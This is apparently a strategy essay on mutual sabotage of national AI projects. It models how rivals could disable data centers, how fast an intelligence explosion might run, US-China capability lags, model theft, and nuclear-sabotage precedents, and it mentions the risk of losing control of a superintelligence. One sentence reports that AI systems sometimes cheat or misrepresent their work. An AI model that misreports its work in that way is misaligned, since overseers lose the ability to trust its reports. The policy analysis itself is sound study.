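Tests of AI models' hacking skill only partly show whether a state could disable a rival's AI project. In a hypothetical example, a new model breaks into a simulated company in 30 percent of runs, up from 5 percent for its predecessor. That is a large increase, but the test can't measure how well a real developer with an alert security team would resist an attack or how quickly it would recover.

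Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for flaws. They have better access to those systems than an outsider does, but they have to fix every flaw that would let an attacker in. Suppose an attacker knows of five such undisclosed flaws, and the developer's AI has a 70 percent chance of finding and fixing each. The chance that it fixes all five is only 17 percent. If the AI improves enough to fix each flaw 95 percent of the time, that chance rises to 77 percent. Better AI might therefore help attackers for some years and then help defenders, though the developer may be unable to fix a flaw in a supplier's product.

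A saboteur also has to do lasting damage after breaking in. An AI that makes break-ins easier doesn't necessarily make their effects last longer, because backups that an intruder can't reach are as useful against an AI hacker as against a human one.

### Ten sites

Mazarr's objection was that a rival would face hundreds of targets. A smaller, invented case shows when the number of sites protects a project.

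Suppose a project runs on ten equal sites, and its rival has an 80 percent chance of disabling each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. On average the rival disables eight. An attacker that is very likely to disable any one site will therefore usually leave at least one running.

But two surviving sites may not be enough for the project to continue. If it needs at least half of its computing power, five sites have to survive, and the chance of that is only 3 percent. The attack would then almost always cripple the project, even though it would rarely destroy every site.

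Now suppose all ten sites use software from the same supplier. The rival has a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw that disables all ten. If it doesn't find one, it attacks each site separately, with a 60 percent chance of success at each. Each site still has an 80 percent chance of going down (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), but the odds for the ten sites as a group change.

| Result | Independent sites | Sites with a shared weakness |
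|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites disabled | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that the rival disables all ten | 11% | 50% |
| Chance that five or more survive | 3% | 18% |

The shared weakness makes an attack much more likely to disable every site, but also more likely to fail. This helps a rival that must disable all ten sites, but one that needs to disable only six would rather attack independent sites, because it can count on some of those attacks working. The shared weakness can also help the owner, who may be able to fix all ten sites at once after discovering it.

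Amazon designed its zones to be independent, and for most accidents, such as a fire in one building, they probably were. But a war can affect more than one zone at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed in the UAE because they relied on one zone standing in for another, and two were lost at the same time. Customers with copies in another region were much better protected.

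If the rival could attack a hundred sites instead of ten, with the same 80 percent success rate at each, it would have practically no chance of disabling all of them but would almost certainly disable more than half. Mazarr denies that it could attack them all. If it could reach only 40, it would disable about 32 and leave 68 running. His objection is strongest when a country's computing power is spread fairly evenly across its sites. If five giant sites hold most of the chips that could train an advanced model, the rival can ignore most of the hundreds of targets.

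### How long the delay would last

The delay is roughly the share of computing power lost multiplied by the time needed to replace it, assuming the work can be divided among any number of sites. Say a project has six months of work left when a rival disables eight of its ten sites, and replacing them takes six months. In that time the two surviving sites do a fifth of the usual work, or 1.2 months' worth. The other 4.8 months of work starts once the lost sites are replaced, so the project finishes 4.8 months late. If replacing the sites takes eight months, the delay is 6.4 months, just over the six months that Delaney used as the minimum for a slowdown.

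Replacement time depends partly on the supply of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, and they include chip factories among the possible targets of covert sabotage. Losing a factory wouldn't stop chips already in use, so it would do little to an almost finished project. But it could greatly prolong recovery from an attack on a data center. It would also hurt the factory's other customers, possibly including the saboteur.

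Builders in the Gulf have also faced delays in getting other equipment because of the worldwide demand for data centers and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, according to EnterpriseAM. By ChinaTalk's estimate, more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies comes from chips abroad that they use remotely. Foreign governments might be able to cut off much of this without sabotage, by ordering the chips' owners to stop serving Chinese customers.

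The earlier formula treated successful sabotage as the end of the project. To allow for delay, let *d* be the share of the prize that the state loses by finishing late. Leaving out any extra punishment, racing is worth

*p*(1 − *qsd*)*B* − *C*

In the original example, the rival was 90 percent likely to act and 90 percent likely to succeed, and racing was worth slightly less than zero. That result assumes that successful sabotage destroys the whole prize (*d* = 1). If the state loses only 30 percent of the prize by finishing late, racing is worth about 28, compared with 40 if nobody interferes, and the state goes ahead. With a five-month delay, the state could lose nearly the whole prize if the rival used the time to finish first, but it might lose very little if the saboteur were a country like Russia, with no leading project of its own.

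A rival could also attack again whenever the owner rebuilt. Amazon's Bahrain region first lost one zone, and repeated disruption then shut it down completely. A series of attacks could keep a project closed for much longer than a single attack, but each would give the owner another reason to retaliate, and after the first, the owner would be more likely to move its work elsewhere.

So far the attacks have done little to stop construction in the Gulf. In October 2026 Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, warned governments and companies there not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that Iran accuses of helping its enemies. Insurance costs have risen sharply, and Tahir Gok, a consultant who follows the industry, told EnterpriseAM that "we need to wait and see". But he and other analysts said that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects had generally continued.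 The builders have kept working within range of Iranian drones for ordinary profits, which are worth far less than a strategic monopoly.

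## Would AI advance slowly enough to leave time to act?

Sabotage might set a project back by five months, but only if the rival acts before the project succeeds. Suppose a rival needs three months to detect a recursion, decide what to do and disable it. A recursion that produced superintelligence in two weeks would finish before the rival could act, while one that took three years would leave plenty of time. But if AI advanced to superintelligence over twenty years, getting a little better at research every few months, the rival might never find a moment that seemed to justify an attack. MAIM therefore needs a moderate takeoff speed, slow enough for a rival to respond but sudden enough for it to see that it should.

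### How long a response takes

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses by severity but don't put times on them. The ranges here are rough illustrations.

| Part of the response | Illustrative range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | One week to six months | An informant in the laboratory could report within days that the researchers had stopped choosing the experiments. Without one, analysts would have to work it out from leaks and published results. |
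| Decision | One day to three months | Leaders could agree in advance to attack on a confirmed alarm. Otherwise they would want inspections, talks with allies and time to argue. |
| Disabling | One day to four months | Missiles, or malicious software already in place, could work within a day. Hackers who still had to break in, or who wanted to spoil a training run unnoticed, would need much longer. |

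The total ranges from nine days to thirteen months. The low end is optimistic, because OpenAI needed nine days just to trace the Hugging Face attack to agents on its own computers.

A state can shorten its response time by breaking into a rival's networks years in advance and having its leaders settle beforehand what would count as proof. But a government that attacks as soon as it gets an alarm can't check it first, and in the earlier example only 30 percent of alarms were correct. Most of what the proponents recommend to make the standoff safer also takes time. A state that demands an inspection, then tries covert sabotage, then waits a month to see whether its rival has understood the warning may spend half a year on these milder steps. The faster it expects a recursion to be, the more reason it has to skip them and start with missile strikes.

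### Weeks, years or no decisive moment

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, giving rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". They paraphrase Abecassis as suggesting days to weeks instead, but Abecassis's essay for MIRI gives no figure of its own. In it, Abecassis cites Hendrycks's estimate that a recursion would probably take months, and replies that others find it plausible that one could move too quickly for a rival to identify and respond to.

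His objection to using a recursion as a red line doesn't depend on a very fast takeoff being likely, because even a modest chance of one weakens deterrence. In the original example, sabotage worked 90 percent of the time and racing was worth slightly less than nothing. If there is a 20 percent chance that the recursion finishes before the rival can act, sabotage works only 72 percent of the time and racing is worth 7.6, so the state goes ahead.

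AI could also advance too gradually for MAIM to work, which is the salami slicing that Abecassis warned about. A limit on the total speedup, say five times the original pace of research, could address this, but a rival abroad would have to tell a fourfold speedup from a sixfold one, when even the companies' own reporting on speedups is patchy.

The worst pattern for MAIM would be a project that advanced too gradually for rivals to identify a clear violation, then too fast for them to act. For example, AI-assisted research might speed up imperceptibly for years, until a laboratory took the last few people out of the process and reached superintelligence within a month.

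Mazarr instead predicts gradual, uneven progress, partly because he thinks developers will probably need new ways of training AI beyond those behind today's language models. In his view, more varied training methods would make AI more likely to become very good at some things long before others.

His gradualism combines a claim about how fast AI will improve with a claim about how fast that will translate into power. AI could improve very quickly and still take years to give its owner much of an advantage. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also allow for this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, writing that even AI that outdid people at everything might have to wait for experiments, specialized materials and regulators.

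The argument is weakest for hacking, where a finished model can be useful at once. Chan and colleagues single out cyberspace as a place where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. A country whose AI had become superb at hacking might be able to secure its data centers long before it had new missiles. Its rival might have years before it faced those missiles, but only weeks in which cyber sabotage could work.

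If Mazarr is right about both AI and power, states following MAIM would have no good moment to attack, but they would also have no strategic monopoly to prevent. He concedes that "a single, profound threshold" could change this, and that leaders who merely believed in a sudden advantage might act on that belief.

### Ten thousand artificial researchers

To show what a recursion might look like, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human. Ten thousand copies of it would do the work of a million people. They suppose that this labor speeds up AI progress only tenfold.

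They don't derive the tenfold figure, but a million researchers might speed up progress only tenfold because they duplicate one another's work and have to wait for experiments to finish. If the laboratory had 1,000 human researchers before, its workforce grows a thousandfold, and a tenfold speedup means that each tenfold increase in researchers makes progress only about 2.2 times as fast. If each increase made progress 3.2 times as fast, the overall speedup would be about 32-fold.

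The figure of ten thousand copies may also be too low. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times lower or higher. This assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

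The time a tenfold speedup leaves to act depends on how far away superintelligence is. If it would take five more years at today's pace, the recursion lasts six months, and a rival that needs three months can stop it halfway. If it would take only one more year, the recursion lasts about five weeks, and the same rival is too late. Fitting five years of progress into two weeks would take a 130-fold speedup. A recursion could therefore last just days or weeks only if the speedup were far larger than the paper's tenfold illustration or if AI were already very close to superintelligence when the recursion began.

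### What the models assume

Economists and AI researchers have tried to calculate the speedup instead of assuming it. Most of their models start with a single project whose stock of chips stays the same, so that all the acceleration comes from better software. Chan and colleagues use this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labor. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The result depends on *r*, which is *λ* divided by *β*. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than research labor and progress slows, but if *r* is above 1, each improvement takes less time than the last.

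Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying estimates, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. They assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate, and find that each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The table follows from those numbers.

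| Months since full automation | Doublings of software quality | Pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 12.5 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 6 | 5.1 |
| 17 | 9 | 11 |

The pace of progress less than doubles in the first eight months, and a foreign analyst could easily mistake that for an unusually productive year. It takes just over a year to triple, then less than five more months to exceed ten times today's pace. A rival therefore has the least evidence of the acceleration during the months when it has the most time to act. By the seventeenth month, the project has made as much software progress as it would have made in about 40 months at today's pace.

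This would support Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, because a state that noticed at once and took thirteen months in all would still intervene before AI was advancing fastest. But several of the assumptions could be wrong in ways that affect this conclusion.

The value of *r* is very uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90 percent ranges extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so the same data are compatible with a recursion that slows down. The *λ* of 1.40 is also unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, since researchers get in one another's way. Capping it at 1 and leaving *β* alone would put *r* at 0.99, just too low for acceleration, although anyone who re-estimated one exponent would probably have to change the other. A likely explanation for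 the high *λ* is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips.

Chips may also limit the recursion directly. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Software alone might be enough if small experiments reliably predict what works at full size. Chan and colleagues say nobody has the data to settle which is true.

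Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add an initial speedup when AI systems start doing the research and a limit on how good software can get, both of which make a large difference. In the table above, the project begins at today's pace. If using AI researchers made progress five times as fast from the first day, the same nine doublings would take about three and a half months instead of seventeen. A low enough limit on software would stop progress before all nine doublings were complete.

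Davidson and Houlden's best guess is that a software-driven explosion has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a decade of progress in a year as "only" a tenfold speedup, but on these estimates it is the less likely outcome. Tom Davidson also worked on the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the broad agreement between that paper and Davidson and Houlden is not independent confirmation.

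Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points to a different constraint, the "generation time" it takes for one AI to produce a better one. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, which allows software quality to become infinite, as it would during the nineteenth month if the table continued. But a laboratory improves its AI in steps. By the ninth doubling, each step would have to take about two weeks, whereas training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more.

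Ord discusses a simple model by Ray Solomonoff in which AIs work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, but the AIs then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. But if no generation can take less than three months, the computers are only 32 times as fast at that point as they were at the start. Ord shows that, in general, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

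This helps a saboteur slightly. If every generation needed a new three-month training run, there would be several runs to attack, and the recursion couldn't finish in two weeks. To go that fast, AIs would have to improve a finished model, for instance by training it further or rewriting the software around it. Chan and colleagues think such shortcuts are possible but don't know how far they could go. Progress could also be fast even if each generation took a fixed time. If four generations of three months each improved AI by factors of two, four, eight and sixteen, the total improvement after a year would be a factor of 1,024.

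### How much of the research AI already does

The evidence from 2026 shows that AI is quickly taking over AI research, but it does not yet show a recursion. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that the share of the company's research that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

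If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To get a tenfold speedup that way, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work instantly. The figure could understate the effect, though, since AI may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

The remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to AI. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI can complete in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent what they have done. Even so, the 22 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, say governments should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. They point to the length of the tasks AI can complete, which has doubled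 about every three months since 2024. If that continued, AI could by mid-2028 do research projects lasting several months.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In recent years, a 1 percent increase in research effort has come with roughly a 1 percent increase in the efficiency of AI algorithms, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. For AI progress to sustain itself, that gain would have to make research 1 percent more productive in turn, or about 15 percent more productive per index point.

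The best available estimate is a productivity gain of 9 percent for each point on the index. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, while Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

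However, the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19 percent a point, well above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that much of the benefit is recent. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that AI was not accelerating itself over the two years as a whole, but weak evidence about the autumn of 2026. Chan and colleagues, relying on the same research, say that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

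Forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster an 8 percent chance, that one measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029. They also cite Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because an AI might be able to build its successor but do so no faster than people had.

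A real acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Suppose half the computing used in training goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up until it is limited by the part that AI can't improve. They also think AI may get much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while improving slowly at messier work. A laboratory could then cross MAIM's red line by having AIs design their own successors, and produce a system that is excellent at programming but is not a superintelligence. A rival that attacked during a growth spurt would start a conflict over a project that was about to stall.

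According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and it can also progress rapidly without being self-amplifying. A rival watching only the pace could therefore miss the start of self-amplification or see it where there is none. The paper's model also allows for the field as a whole to become self-amplifying if laboratories share their improvements, even though no single laboratory is. MAIM is poorly equipped to handle this case, because a state could disable any one laboratory and the acceleration might continue.

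## How large are the leads, and what does a small lead mean?

A rival that waits also falls further behind if takeoff is faster. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage, partly because China was only about six months behind in 2025. A commenter on their essay replied that a short lead could still become a large gap in capability if progress accelerated.

The lead in time and the gap in capability are different quantities. Two cars ten seconds apart in a traffic jam, moving at 10 kilometers an hour, have about 28 meters between them. When the first car reaches the open road and speeds up to 100, the distance grows until the second car has sped up too, and then stays at about 280 meters, although the second car is still ten seconds behind.

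### How four months becomes forty

Suppose a rival is *L* months behind and both states advance at today's pace. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to take over the research, which makes progress *a* times as fast. The rival gets the same speedup when its own AI reaches that level, *L* months later. In the meantime, after *t* months, the leader has made *at* months' worth of progress at today's pace and the rival has made *t*. The gap between them is

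*L* + (*a* − 1)*t*

When the rival's speedup begins, *t* equals *L* and the gap has grown to *aL*. The gap stays that size while both continue at the higher speed. With a four-month lead and a tenfold speedup, it grows from 4 months at the start to 13 after one month, 22 after two, 31 after three and 40 after four.

Forty months is slightly longer than the time between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. A much smaller speedup would hardly matter. At the 1.35-fold speedup calculated earlier from Anthropic's figures, a four-month lead would grow to 5.4 months. Hendrycks and Khoja also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a month. At that speed, a four-month lead would grow to 40 years.

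The lead in time stays at four months throughout. If superintelligence is five years away at today's pace when the leader begins a tenfold recursion, the leader reaches it after six months and the rival after ten. The leader would have the only superintelligence for four months. Whether that amounts to a strategic monopoly depends on what the leader could do in that time, for example whether it could shut down the rival's project by hacking.

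The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The speedup arrives all at once. If it builds up gradually, the gap at any moment is the amount of progress the leader has made in the last *L* months. On the accelerating path calculated earlier from Chan and colleagues' figures, a rival four and a half months behind would be one doubling of software quality short at first and five doublings short by the seventeenth month. That is a gap of about 22 months.
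- The leader doesn't run into a limit. If a tenfold recursion stalled after 20 months' worth of progress, the gap would peak at 22 months instead of 40, and the rival would catch up four months after the leader stalled.
- The rival gets the same speedup, which probably requires a similar number of chips.
- The rival learns nothing from the leader, and neither sabotages the other.

### How far behind China is

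Most recent estimates put China four to eight months behind. Epoch AI compares models by their scores on its Capabilities Index, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. Two other estimates cover only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, or open models for short, while developers of closed models sell access and keep the model itself private.

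| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Wildeford and Delaney, 2025 | China and the United States | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the leading American models, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
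| CAISI, on a Chinese model of June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, on GLM-5.2's successor | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

Any such figure depends on the date, because the lag grows by a month every month until a new Chinese model comes out, and then drops. In Epoch AI's data it reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

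The four-month figure understates how far the open models lag. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the test results. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a step that took OpenAI more than eight months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. CAISI's longer estimate for DeepSeek V4 is consistent with this, since two of CAISI's nine tests used material kept from developers.

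A country can have the best model for designing web pages and still be well behind in hacking, which matters more for sabotage and defense. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some observers thought America's lead had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of software that users see. The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in hacking, although CAISI's estimate of its hacking skill came from a single set of 41 tasks.

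Differences in score can be as misleading as headlines. In October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3 percent behind, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. The estimate came from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. When the leading models answer most of a test's questions correctly, a better model can't score much higher. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited another index, on which the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a difference of 28 percent. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how quickly scores on that test have been rising.

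Tom's Hardware also suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to copy. This is a journalist's forecast, and it starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open models in general lag by three to six months.

### Open models are not China

Comparing open and closed models is a convenient but imperfect substitute for comparing China and the United States. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, but American companies also publish open models, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed, as Alibaba has done with Qwen 4. AISI wanted to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking abilities and no safeguards. It wasn't studying national rivalry.

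If China's government took over a leading laboratory and stopped it from releasing anything, the open models would reflect only China's past capabilities. The closed American models also understate American capabilities, because developers hold back some of their strongest systems. The lag between the two countries' best private models could therefore be longer or shorter than the four-month lag between their public ones.

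AISI's results show how a lead in time can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from between November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded. AISI says it can't predict from its results whether later open models will match those jumps. Even if one does within seven months, defenders in the leading country will have had much better tools in the meantime.

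### Chips and the next lead

For a recursion, a gap in computing power may matter more than a gap between released models, because a developer's current chips limit how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do. A released model shows what the developer could build with the chips it had some months earlier.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that China's main constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory, where it is far behind. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but doesn't make up for the shortage of advanced ones. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Once AIs did the research, having fewer staff would matter less and having fewer chips would matter more.

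According to specifications given by Tom's Hardware, Huawei would need 25 of its upcoming Ascend 950DT chips to match the computing speed of one Nvidia Rubin chip when running trained models, and about five to match its memory bandwidth. Actual performance may differ from these specifications, and better algorithms could make up some of the gap.

If the chip shortage limits the rival to a fivefold speedup while the leader gets a tenfold one, the rival needs twelve months of recursion to reach superintelligence instead of six. It still starts four months after the leader, so it finishes in month 16, ten months after the leader. With equal speedups, the lead would have stayed at four months. A rival that could run only a tenth as many AI researchers would be limited to roughly half the leader's speed, on the earlier assumption that ten times as many researchers make progress about 2.2 times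 as fast.

The rival might also slow down just as the leader speeds up. Many people believe Chinese developers have made much of their progress through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), though several leading Chinese companies deny it. If they do depend on distillation, today's lag is small partly because they can learn quickly from American models once these are on sale. A leader that kept the models produced by its recursion inside the laboratory would cut off that help.

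### What a small lead does to the threat

A small lead makes sabotage more valuable to the trailing rival. In the earlier example of ten sites, an attack delayed a project by 4.8 months. If the rival is four months behind, that delay lets it finish first. If it is twelve months behind, it still finishes about seven months after the leader unless it attacks again. Sabotage therefore threatens a much larger share of what the leader stands to gain when the race is close, which makes the threat a better deterrent.

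The leader can also threaten to retaliate, because a rival four months behind has a valuable project of its own that the leader can delay. If each side sets the other back by 4.8 months, the leader is still four months ahead, and both have lost time and money. Wildeford and Delaney assume an American lead but note that much of the same logic could apply if the United States fell behind.

However, a close race also gives the laggard a reason not to attack. It may think it can win, or expect to stay only a few months behind in capability as well as in time. By the formula, the second belief is reasonable only if the laggard expects little or no speedup.

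When the lead is large, the laggard has more to fear from the leader and less to lose if the leader retaliates against its AI. But the leader's AI may also be good enough to find and repair the flaws a saboteur would use. In the extreme case, the leader would have what Mazarr calls a "veto power" over the attack. In the original example, suppose a larger lead raises the chance that the rival acts from 50 to 90 percent but cuts the chance that its sabotage works from 90 to 40 percent. The value of racing then rises from 17.5 to 22, so the rival deters less even though it is more likely to act. If the laggard can see that its chances are getting worse, it has a reason to attack early.

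American advocates of caution and American advocates of stability disagree about how large the US lead over China should be. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. If the United States halved its pace and China kept going at full speed, a six-month lead would run out after a year. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied "the larger, the better". Mazarr would rather keep the two countries roughly even. Beijing might see a lead large enough to let Washington slow down safely as the start of a strategic monopoly.

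However, the size of the lead affects only half of the original dilemma. A rival close behind has less reason to fear domination, but it would still be in danger if the leader lost control of a superintelligence. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the leader's allies to be gravely concerned about a recursion.

### Stealing the model

A state that can't build a model as good as the leader's may be able to steal it. Suppose the leader is two months into a recursion that speeds up its progress tenfold, and the gap has reached 22 months. If the rival steals the leader's latest model, the gap disappears, and the rival can set its own copies to work on the next generation. If it has enough chips for the same speedup, it stays level. If it is limited to a fivefold speedup, it falls behind by five months of progress every month, so the gap is back to 20 months after four months, and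 the rival would have to keep stealing models to keep up.

Theft therefore closes a gap between models much better than a gap in chips. For a nervous government, it has some advantages over sabotage, since it leaves the victim's project running and may go unnoticed. But it does not reduce the danger of losing control, and could increase it by starting a second recursion. A leader that discovered the theft might also speed up.

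A country that is behind in AI can feel safer while it is able to steal the leader's models. If Chinese officials believe they can copy any American model within weeks, they have less reason to attack the data center running it. Better security at American laboratories would remove that option and might make sabotage more attractive. This is one argument for the middle level of security that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

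### States with little AI to lose

Russia has no leading AI project that others could sabotage in retaliation. It can download an open Chinese model that is some months behind the best American one, but it is much further from being able to build a rival to either. Threatening Russia's AI would be nearly pointless, so a country leading in AI that wanted to deter Russian sabotage would have to threaten something else, such as Russia's economy or armed forces.

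Russia would also gain less from a successful attack than China would. If Russia delayed the leading American project by 4.8 months while China was four months behind, the Chinese project would finish first. Unless Russia preferred to depend on China, it would have to keep sabotaging both projects. Its best outcome might be a long standoff in which nobody built superintelligence.

A state in this position might find stealing a model more useful than sabotage. Even a stolen model that it couldn't improve might help its hackers and weapons designers. If it thought it could do neither, it might turn to the preventive war that Hendrycks and Khoja warn about. Russia still has a large nuclear arsenal, and if its leaders expected a foreign superintelligence to make that arsenal useless, they would have a reason to threaten to use it before that happened. A small gap between the United States and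 China would do little to restrain them.

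## What attacks on nuclear programs, war games and governments' conduct show

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from building superintelligence. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, and Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

### Bombed reactors and broken centrifuges

| Attack | What the attacker could see | What it destroyed | Delay | What the target did next |
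|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A reactor that France had sold openly | The reactor | Uncertain: Iraq was close to a bomb ten years later | Started a secret program using a different method |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A disguised reactor, reportedly known from photographs taken inside | The reactor | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site and denied that it had held a reactor |
| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2009 | The detailed layout of the machinery | About 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates run from almost nothing to two years | Replaced the centrifuges and added more |
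| Israeli and American strikes, Iran, June 2025 | Plants that inspectors had visited for years | Much of the known enrichment equipment | A few months to two years, by early American estimates | Kept inspectors away from the bombed sites |

Israel destroyed Osirak before Iraq had loaded it with fuel, and Iraq never replaced it. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was harder and slower than using a reactor but much easier to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found more than twice as many nuclear sites as the planners of the American bombing campaign had known about.

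The Syrian case is the strongest evidence that sabotage can work. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building held a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they couldn't find a plant for extracting plutonium. Israel bombed it anyway, and Syria seems never to have tried again. Syria had put everything into one building and had relied on North Korean help that it could not easily get again. A leading AI developer, with its own engineers and saved copies of its models, could start over much more easily.

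The Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, is probably the nearest precedent for covertly spoiling a training run. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. The operators took a long time to suspect sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect, but the damage was modest. Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges there, which matches the 11 percent that Abecassis cites, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Security researchers identified the worm in 2010, after which Iran could look for it and remove it.

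In June 2025 the United States dropped some of its largest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant Iran had built inside a mountain. Afterwards, inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel bombed Iran again. Preemption against Iran can therefore fairly be called ongoing, which suggests how much work it can take, even against a much weaker country.

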